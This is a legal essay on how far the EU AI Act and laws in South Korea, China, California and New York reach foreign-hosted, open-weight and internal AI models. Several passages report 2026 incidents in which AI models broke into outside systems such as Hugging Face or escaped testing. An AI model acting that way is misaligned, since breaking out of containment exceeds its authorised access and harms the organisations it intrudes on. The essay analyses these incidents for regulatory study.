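Developers can object that these rules expose them to the law of every country where someone might read an answer. The Delaware company dealt with a customer in São Paulo but ended up in court in Hamburg. It can't study the tort law of nearly 200 countries before its model answers a question about fumigation, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk.

In *C-251/20* (2021), Gtflix, a Czech company, sued a Hungarian film producer in France over disparaging comments the producer had posted online. The CJEU held that Gtflix could seek damages in any member state where people could read the comments, but only for the harm suffered in that state. The European Commission reports criticism that this "mosaic" approach multiplies the number of courts without serving anyone's legitimate interests. A model that repeats one falsehood to users across Europe could similarly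 lead to lawsuits in many member states.

Foreseeability tests usually limit where a defendant can be sued and which country's law applies. Rome II protects a manufacturer from the law of a country where it couldn't reasonably expect its product to be sold. The recitals to Brussels Ia caution against suing a defendant in a court that it "could not reasonably have foreseen". In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011) that a worker who had lost four fingers in an English company's machine could not sue the company in New Jersey, because the company had not deliberately sought business there.

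These tests protect a developer that sells in a few countries and blocks the rest. They do little for one that accepts customers from everywhere, but such a company has chosen to earn money in those countries and can build the cost of claims into its prices, as car makers do. The tests mostly concern where a company sells, not how far its customers pass on the model's answers. Rome II's general rule has no foreseeability test, so outside the product rule a developer can face German law even if it had no reason to expect harm in Germany.

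The objection is most persuasive for a small developer that publishes weights. It receives no payment from distant users that could cover claims, and it can't withdraw the model from a country whose law turns out to be strict. The exception for non-commercial open-source software protects some of these developers from liability under the EU directive, but a claimant who can prove negligence may still sue them where the injury happened.

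## The EU AI Act: access to the market as the test

The court in Hamburg can help the warehouse employee only after the injury. The EU AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, mostly on companies that offer AI products to people in the Union. Whether it applies depends little on where a model is located. The Act can apply in full to a model that runs only in Singapore and may not apply at all to one with a backup copy in Dublin.

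*Article 2* of the EU AI Act lists whom the law covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act that July to make it easier to apply. It changed the paragraphs of Article 2 on product safety law and personal data but did not change this list.

### Who is covered

| Limb of Article 2(1) | Who | Connection to the Union | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
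| (a) | Providers, wherever established | They place a system or model on the Union market, or put a system into service there | Systems and general-purpose models |
| (b) | Deployers | They are established or located in the Union | Systems |
| (c) | Providers and deployers in other countries | Somebody uses the system's output in the Union | Systems |
| (d), (e) | Importers, distributors and product manufacturers | They bring or sell a system, or a product containing one, on the Union market | Systems |

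The list ends with representatives of foreign providers and with affected people in the Union, who gain rights instead of duties. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A system is a working product built around a model, so the Delaware company's weights are a model and a chatbot that runs on them is a system.

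The distinction between models and systems matters most for limb (c), which mentions only systems. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply only if somebody places the model on the Union market. If a model's answers reach Germany but the model itself has not been placed on that market, its developer doesn't have to document its training or test it for dangerous abilities.

Recital 22 explains why the output limb exists. Suppose the Hamburg business sends its job applications to the firm in São Paulo, which ranks the applicants with an AI system and sends back a list. Nobody has sold or used the system in the Union, yet its output affects who gets a job in Hamburg. Without limb (c), European companies could avoid the Act's rules on hiring and other high-risk uses by outsourcing those uses outside the Union.

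The recital describes output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article requires only that it "is used" there. If the article's wording prevails, a Brazilian firm that writes a report for a Brazilian client could come under EU law because the client forwarded it to Hamburg. The recital isn't binding by itself, but its narrower wording fits the stated purpose of preventing circumvention.

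The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) adopt something close to the narrower reading. They concern Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark or label some AI-generated content. The Commission says "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the Union shouldn't by itself make the Act apply to a foreign provider that offers nothing there. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its output will be used in the Union. A briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), lists this passage among the additions to the May draft. The guidelines don't bind the courts or guarantee the same reading for hiring or other high-risk uses.

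### Placing a model on the market

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes it available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of how this happens:

- The company offers the model through a software library, or uploads it to a public repository for download.
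- It offers access through an API (an interface that lets other programs send queries to the model) or a cloud computing service.
- It delivers a physical copy, or copies the model onto a customer's own infrastructure.
- It builds the model into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app.
- It uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

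None of these depends on where the weights are. If the Delaware company sells API access to customers in Hamburg, it has placed the model on the Union market, even if every query goes to Singapore. Keeping a backup in Ireland while serving only customers in Brazil would not count. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's briefing, notes that the Commission made all its examples EU-specific in the final version, which confirms that a release elsewhere isn't enough.

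A model can reach the Union through another company. Suppose the Delaware company deals only with the Brazilian firm, which builds the model into a warehouse safety app and sells the app in Germany. The European Commission considers the model to be on the Union market as soon as the app is. The Delaware company then has a provider's duties even though it has no European customers.

The Delaware company can avoid this if it has excluded the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distributing and using the model there, and integrating it into systems meant for the Union. The Brazilian firm then becomes the provider of the model as well as the app, but it could hardly meet the resulting obligations. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation must describe the model's architecture, training process, data, computation and energy consumption, and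 a firm with only API access knows very little about these. Without the Delaware company's help, the Brazilian firm would probably have to keep the app out of Germany.

### Thresholds and representatives

The Commission uses computation to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

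6 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 10²³ FLOP

The threshold is only a guide. A model that just transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The model in the running example is above this threshold, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from the computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

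The thresholds determine how heavy the duties are, but they don't bring a model under the Act. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it only in Brazil does not have to notify the Commission.

The European Commission also uses computation to decide when somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider. The threshold is a third of the original training computation, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Delaware company's model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, which spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But computation is a poor measure of danger here, because somebody can strip a model's safeguards with very little of it. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the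 model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could still treat somebody who makes a dangerous modification with little computation as a new provider.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative is the Commission's contact in the EU, and keeps a copy of the documentation and answers the Commission's questions. Providers are exempt from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, don't charge for it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage. They still need a public summary of the training content and a copyright policy, which under recital 106 also covers training outside the EU.

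The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If the Delaware company publishes its weights, it therefore still needs a representative.

### Military use, research and models kept in-house

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts systems that aren't on the Union market if their output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes. France's armed forces can therefore use a targeting system built on a Mistral model without complying with the Act. Mistral still has duties as the provider of its models, because the exemption covers only systems and Mistral also sells the models to ordinary businesses.

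Article 2 has two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Paragraph 8 is of limited help to a company that intends to release a model in Europe. If the company knows that a training run in Texas will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, its two-week period for notifying the Commission may start before the run ends. Providers must also manage systemic risks throughout the model's life, including its development. Orrick complains that the guidelines on general-purpose models add little detail about the development phase, although the Commission had promised to clarify it.

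It is harder to say what happens if only the Delaware company's own engineers use the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, works through the arguments on whether the Act covers such use. The best argument for covering it combines two provisions:

1. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union". If the company builds the model into a coding tool and engineers in a Dublin office use it, the tool arguably meets this definition.
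2. Under recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

One office in Dublin could thus bring a model under the Act even if the company has never sold it. This argument would not apply to a company whose engineers all work in Virginia. If that company sent the tool's results to colleagues in Dublin, limb (c) might cover the tool, but not the model itself.

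There are good objections to the view that the Act covers internal use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. The definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo replies that companies almost always build a model into a system before using it for serious work, and that it would be odd for the Act to cover weak internal systems but exempt the most powerful ones.

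AI companies could also describe their internal work as research. To separate scientific research from product development, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but a model that writes the code for the company's next commercial model would not be, because it serves product development on a large scale. The comparison is sensible, but no court has to accept it, and AI research has no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

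The Commission's example of internal use supports applying the Act to at least some of these models. Its wording is ambiguous, because "in the Union" may describe only the people whose rights are affected and not the third parties who receive the product. But if no link to the Union were required, the example would cover any company in the world that relies on its own model to serve domestic customers, which can't be what the Commission meant.

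An internal model can affect outsiders even if its developer never sells it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. If a break-in like this exposed European users' personal data, the model would have affected people's rights in the Union. It is less clear that the company would have been using the model for an "internal process" that affected those rights, because nobody intended the break-in. If the Act covered the model only after such an accident, it also couldn't make the company test the model beforehand.

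### The Brazilian report

In the running example, if the Delaware company also sells its model to German customers, the model is on the Union market. The company then has the same duties whether or not anyone in Hamburg reads the Brazilian report.

Suppose instead that it has no European customers. The Brazilian firm is a deployer outside the Union, and it sells the report to a business in Hamburg, so it clearly foresees that somebody will use the output there. Limb (c) therefore covers the firm, but it has almost no duties under the Act, because a deployer's duties depend on what it uses the system for. Fumigation advice isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the duty to label AI-written text applies only to texts published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

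The Act is less likely to apply to the Delaware company. If it did, Article 50 would require the company to put a machine-readable mark on the text its chatbot generates. But the European Commission would probably treat the report as incidental downstream use unless the company knew that its customer wrote for Germans. The duties for general-purpose models don't apply, because no one has placed the model on the Union market. Germany can therefore have a strong claim to decide the employee's lawsuit without having a right to inspect how the company tested the model.

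The result changes if the Brazilian firm uses the system to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The firm's duties would then include arranging human oversight and monitoring the system, although the 2026 amendments postponed when these duties start to apply. The system's provider would have much heavier duties.

### A licence that bars Europeans

A developer in Berlin could still find a copy of the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, although Meta's licence withheld them from Europeans. Whether Meta placed those models on the Union market depends on whether uploading them counts as doing so. The Commission's example of placing a model on the market is uploading it to a repository "for direct download on the Union market". Meta could argue that it offered Europeans nothing. EU product law supports this argument to some extent, because it generally treats an online offer as made in the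 Union only if it is aimed at buyers there, and a page isn't aimed at them just because people in Berlin can open it. The argument would be stronger if Meta also blocked European downloads.

Another weakness of the Llama licence was that it let Europeans use products containing the multimodal models, so an American company could build one into an app and sell the app in Germany. Under the Commission's later guidelines, an exclusion has to cover integration into such products. Meta's didn't, so Meta would count as the provider once the app went on sale. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

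A developer that excludes Europeans also loses the open-source exemption. To qualify, the European Commission requires that anyone interested can obtain the model, and it allows checks on users only if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A licence that excludes 27 countries can hardly meet these conditions. Losing the exemption doesn't matter while the exclusion works. If the exclusion fails, the developer of a model below 10²⁵ FLOP has to appoint a representative and write documentation, duties it could have avoided by letting Europeans in.

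Suppose the Delaware company publishes its weights with a legally sound exclusion of the EU market, and copies circulate in Europe anyway. A hobbyist in Berlin has no duties under the Act, which exempts personal, non-professional use. A Berlin company that builds the model into a product becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must evaluate the model, summarise training data it has never seen and keep the weights secure, although anyone can download them. The company has no workable way to comply, so the exclusion in effect bans European businesses from building the model into products but doesn't stop copies from circulating.

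The EU made some allowance for this loss of control when it amended the Act. A new prohibition covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, including some that merely lack adequate safeguards. The EU explains in the recitals that a provider that keeps control through a platform could track and report misuse. It also explains that a provider's duty to correct problems depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source release as the example.

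### Models withheld from Europe

A developer may also withhold a model from almost everyone. Suppose the Delaware company builds a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and gives it only to ten American partners. One partner finds a flaw in a program that a Munich hospital uses and sends the hospital a report. A criminal steals another partner's password and uses the model to break into the same hospital's computer systems.

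The helpful partner falls under limb (c) because it intended its output to be used in Munich, though it would have few duties. The break-in probably doesn't bring the Delaware company under the Act, because the criminal's use was unauthorised. The model isn't on the Union market in either case, so the EU can't demand the company's safety tests. If a partner built the model into a security product and sold that product to the hospital, the model would be on the Union market unless the company had excluded the Union.

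European officials had a similar problem with Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. In June the American export order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations between Brussels and the company, according to The New Indian Express (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Euronews put the delay at three months (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

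The EU had to negotiate because the Act gives it authority over models on its market but doesn't oblige a developer to offer a model there. The Commission also couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August. After that date, it could argue that Anthropic had placed Mythos 5's weights on the Union market when it first offered Fable 5 to Europeans, because the two were the same underlying model. If "the model" means the weights, this would let the Commission ask about the abilities that Fable's safeguards hid. Anthropic could reply that a version with fewer safeguards poses different risks and counts as a separate product. Treating the weights as the model fits the Act better, because the Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it, and separate classifiers belong to the system.

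Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because the companies still decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and needn't disclose that these are their own decisions. A European team in San Francisco would see models before release, which the market test doesn't guarantee. But it would need the company's consent or American cooperation, since EU officials have no powers of inspection there.

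### Is the output limb too broad, or too weak?

Critics have objected to the output limb since the Commission's first draft in 2021. One complaint is that it covers far too many people, because text and images spread easily across borders. The Commission's recent guidance only partly addresses this, since it treats posting a deepfake on the open internet as authorising its distribution in the Union. A newspaper in São Paulo that illustrates a story on its website with a deepfake would therefore have to label it under EU law, even if it wrote only for Brazilians. The guidance is more lenient towards providers.

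The limb imposes few duties on most of those it covers, as the fumigation report showed, and labelling a deepfake takes little work. This is a fair defence of the limb in the newspaper's case, but a weaker one for a foreign provider of a high-risk system, which would need a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For that provider, the difference between "is used" and "intended to be used" could cost a lot of money, so it would be better for the article itself to settle which one applies.

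The other complaint is that nobody can enforce the limb. When the Brazilian firm sends its ranking of applicants to Hamburg, the list looks the same whether a person or a machine produced it. An analyst in São Paulo could rewrite the system's recommendation and claim that a human wrote it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and one of its categories is arranging activities to fall outside the Act's scope. Keeping the system abroad and importing only its conclusions would be an obvious example.

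Part of the answer is that there is usually a buyer in the Union. The Commission explains in its transparency guidelines that a deployer doesn't need technical control of a system if it decides what the system is for and how to use it. If the Hamburg business tells its contractor to rank applicants with AI and specifies how, it is arguably a deployer itself under limb (b), and German authorities can fine it at home. But a business that commissions the work and leaves the method to the contractor is not a deployer. The Commission's example is a company that hires an advertising agency. This gives businesses a reason not to ask how their contractors work.

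A model that a foreign developer gives away may have no buyer. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that open-source providers simply declare that they comply, that regulators can't verify this, and that developers outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the rules. This is largely right about developers with no business in Europe. A company like Meta is in a different position because it has billions of dollars of European revenue, even when it charges nothing for its models.

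### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. On paper, this version of the effects doctrine is broader than the EU's test because it doesn't require anyone to place anything on a market. A withheld model that disrupted Korean businesses could arguably fall under it. Like the EU, South Korea exempts AI that is only for defence or national security.

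The Korean duties are lighter. The special safety duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, so they would not apply to the Delaware company's model. A foreign company needs a representative in Korea only if it has total annual sales of at least a trillion won, AI sales of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a foreign company that ignored the law would risk its reputation in Korea more than its money.

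China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures therefore don't cover internal use, a point on which the EU's rules are less clear, or a Chinese company's service offered only to customers in Indonesia.

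| Situation | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sells a foreign-hosted model to the local public | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A local business relies on a foreign firm's AI-written report | The firm is covered, but the model's developer probably isn't | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| A foreign developer uses a model only internally | Disputed | Covered if it affects the Korean market or users | Not covered |

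The Chinese measures also let the internet regulator have other authorities block foreign services that break the rules. China already filters its internet connections to the rest of the world, so it can block a hosted model at the border without finding the developer or its assets. Blocking does not affect published weights that somebody in Shanghai has already downloaded.

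## Enforcing frontier safety rules at the point of deployment

In many countries, people use models whose developers and weights are elsewhere. Their governments can still set conditions on domestic use and require any developer who wants local customers to test its model, secure it and report accidents. In the running example, suppose the Delaware company deletes its Irish copy and serves its German customers from Singapore. It would have no weights or staff in Germany, but it could still lose its German revenue. Some would argue that this gives Germany, or the EU on its behalf, enough leverage to keep people there safe from the model.

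### What the AI Office can demand

The EU has the strongest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce their providers' duties in three steps:

1. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
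2. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
3. Under *Article 93*, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

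The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the Delaware company had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A provider can also be fined for refusing to hand over information or give access to its model, even if the model is safe. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the 3 per cent maximum is lower than the 4 per cent under the EU's data protection law and the 6 per cent under its Digital Services Act for online platforms. However, the Commission imposes the fines itself and doesn't have to wait for 27 national regulators.

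An evaluator in Brussels can run most tests on a model whose weights are in Singapore, because these tests only require sending it questions, as a customer would. Some tests need more access, such as checking how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, but the developer can allow those on its own servers.

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they are released in the EU. This power is not a licensing requirement. Article 92 has no approval step, so a provider can release a model first and answer questions about it later.

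For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back or disabling it for those who already have it. The Delaware company could withdraw and recall a hosted model in minutes by closing its European customers' accounts, but it couldn't recall published weights.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, including how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission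 can send a second one and then fine the company.

The harder cases came from that summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

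By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information, the mildest of its powers, and was assessing the replies. This pace is normal for the Commission, which took more than a year to issue any fines under the Digital Services Act, but AI developers may replace a model several times in that period.

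The requests also showed how much a distant regulator depends on what developers tell it. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act about an incident in May, when its models got out of testing and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The Office may not have enough staff to do this. Christoph calls its systemic-risk unit small and cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

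It is also unclear whether the Act covers accidents in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Lawyers have pointed to the Act's exemption for research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that applying the Act to unreleased models is a complex question because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Both sides could be partly right. If a company later sells a model in the EU, it makes sense for the duties to have covered its development, since otherwise the company could ignore the risks until launch. That argument doesn't apply to a model the company never sells.

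On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission wouldn't say which versions were available in the EU. This matters because withdrawing an internal research model from a market it never entered would change nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares about a related problem: a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators consider measures such as cutting off models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem. A company would have to apply such a measure inside its own laboratory, where the AI Office would find it hard to check.

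### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

National regulators acted against foreign models before the AI Act applied to those models. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it complied by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had explained its use of data more fully, given Europeans a form for opting out of having their data used in training, and started asking Italians to confirm their age.

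This was a quick success for a regulator with no power over the servers, but it changed the service more than the model. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people and offered to delete the information instead. The regulator also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

Italians also found ways around the block. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location also rose during this time. A determined user could therefore get past the block in a couple of days. That is tolerable when the aim is to protect privacy, but much less so when the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from criminals.

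DeepSeek was less cooperative. In January 2025 it told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek had not stopped sending users' data to China.

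Throughout these disputes, anyone in Rome, Seoul or Berlin could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and American cloud companies were already offering it on their own servers. The regulators knew this, but they objected to the transfer of personal data to China, and a copy running in Berlin sends none there. If they had been worried that R1 could help somebody make a weapon, blocking the app would have been almost useless, since the person most likely to misuse the model would also be willing to download the weights.

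### Clearview AI

OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers, but European regulators have no customers to withhold from Clearview AI. This American company has collected tens of billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and maintains that EU data protection law doesn't apply to it.

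Britain's regulator had to litigate the same point. It fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal cancelled the fine the next year, holding that the company's work fell outside British law because it served only foreign law enforcement. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that the law did cover Clearview's processing, because customers used the service to monitor people's behaviour. It sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal, so more than three years after issuing the fine, the regulator had still not collected it.

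No European regulator is publicly known to have collected its fine either. France added a penalty of €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying. The injured employee in Hamburg could ask an American court to enforce a judgment for damages, but a regulator can't simply do the same with a fine, because the uniform state law on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties.

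Americans have had more success against the same company because their courts have power over Clearview's contracts and shares, which a Dutch regulator does not. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a court approved a settlement of other claims, which gave the people in the photographs a stake in the company worth about $50 million.

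### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws specifically on frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law.

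| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Annual revenue that triggers heavier duties | More than $500 million | The same |
| Link to the state | None in the definitions | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

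The Delaware company's model falls below both computation thresholds.

SB 53 attaches duties to several events. A person or company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a large enough model. The developer must publish a report on each new model before or when it makes the model available to others. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The duty to send these summaries doesn't depend on deployment, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping the model to itself.

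SB 53's text doesn't require a developer to have any connection to California, so read literally, it covers a Shanghai company that has never had a Californian customer. A court would almost certainly require some connection, because the US Constitution does. The omission rarely matters in practice, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. SB 53 therefore mostly regulates companies based in the state that passed it, and its success would be little evidence of what Germany can achieve with developers based abroad.

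New York is a better test because fewer of the large developers are based there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the Act applies only to models with the link shown in the table. A Californian company that sells access to New Yorkers has deployed its model in New York. "Operating" may also cover an unreleased model that the company's engineers use in a Manhattan office. The Act would then apply to an internal model because of where it is used, whether or not anyone had sold it.

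According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and the state's attorney general can also enforce it. Neither New York nor California requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The penalties are modest by European standards, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The reporting duties are also narrower than they sound. Under SB 53, theft of the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count either, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

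A federal challenge could still overturn both laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Congress could pre-empt both laws but does not appear to have done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. New York has left room for federal standards. Davis Polk notes that the state's new office can accept federal rules or guidance as an alternative way to report incidents.

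The constitutional arguments concern interstate commerce and free speech. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. That ruling gives more support to a law that sets conditions on sales within a state than to one that regulates a Texas company with no Californian business. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the narrower scope of New York's law may help it survive legal challenges. On speech, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that California probably couldn't force the social media company X to report its policies on categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could similarly object to having to publish its view of catastrophic risk. California could answer that it mostly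 requires factual information about a product's safety, and that courts are more lenient toward disclosure requirements of this kind.

### Which rules a country of use can enforce

The table assumes that the country has users but neither the developer nor the weights, and that the developer cares about the country's market.

| Rule | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model used only internally |
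|---|---|---|---|
| Security during training | Partly: it can demand evidence before sale but can't inspect the site | Only before publication, and then only partly | No, unless it makes this a condition for the developer's other sales |
| Testing before release | Yes, for release in that country | Only if the developer delays publication everywhere | No, because there is no release |
| Incident reporting | Yes, if the developer is honest | Partly: local businesses can report, but the developer may not know | Rarely, unless staff use the model in the country |
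| Restrictions on use | Yes, through the developer and local businesses | Yes against businesses, poorly against private users | Only for use by staff in the country |

A country that enforces safety rules at deployment can only partly enforce security during training, because it checks only after training ends. If thieves copy the weights in Texas halfway through the training run, Germany learns of the weak security months later, when the company applies for access to the German market. Refusing access then punishes the company but doesn't recover the weights. The threat of refusing access works better on a developer that expects to return with its next model and knows in advance what Germany will ask.

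Testing before release has a different weakness. Suppose Germany's tests find that the Delaware company's model gives useful help with biological weapons. Germany can block the hosted model for German customers, but the company can still sell it in Brazil. If the company instead publishes the weights in Brazil, people in Germany can download them, so the block fails even there.

### Harm from abroad

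Conditions on use work best against harm that starts with a local user. If a German hospital wants a model to recommend doses, Germany can require tests of the model's accuracy, and the hospital is unlikely to risk its licence by secretly using an unapproved one. The same applies to banks deciding on loans and employers choosing staff. Regulators can find and penalise these users, so it hardly matters where the weights are.

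A cyberattack on that hospital is different, because the attacker may never have been in Germany. Suppose thirty countries require the Delaware company to block requests for attack code and Brazil does not. An attacker in São Paulo can use the unrestricted service against Hamburg, and an attacker in Hamburg can pretend to be in São Paulo. Germany's rule protects the hospital from both attackers only if the company applies it to all its customers.

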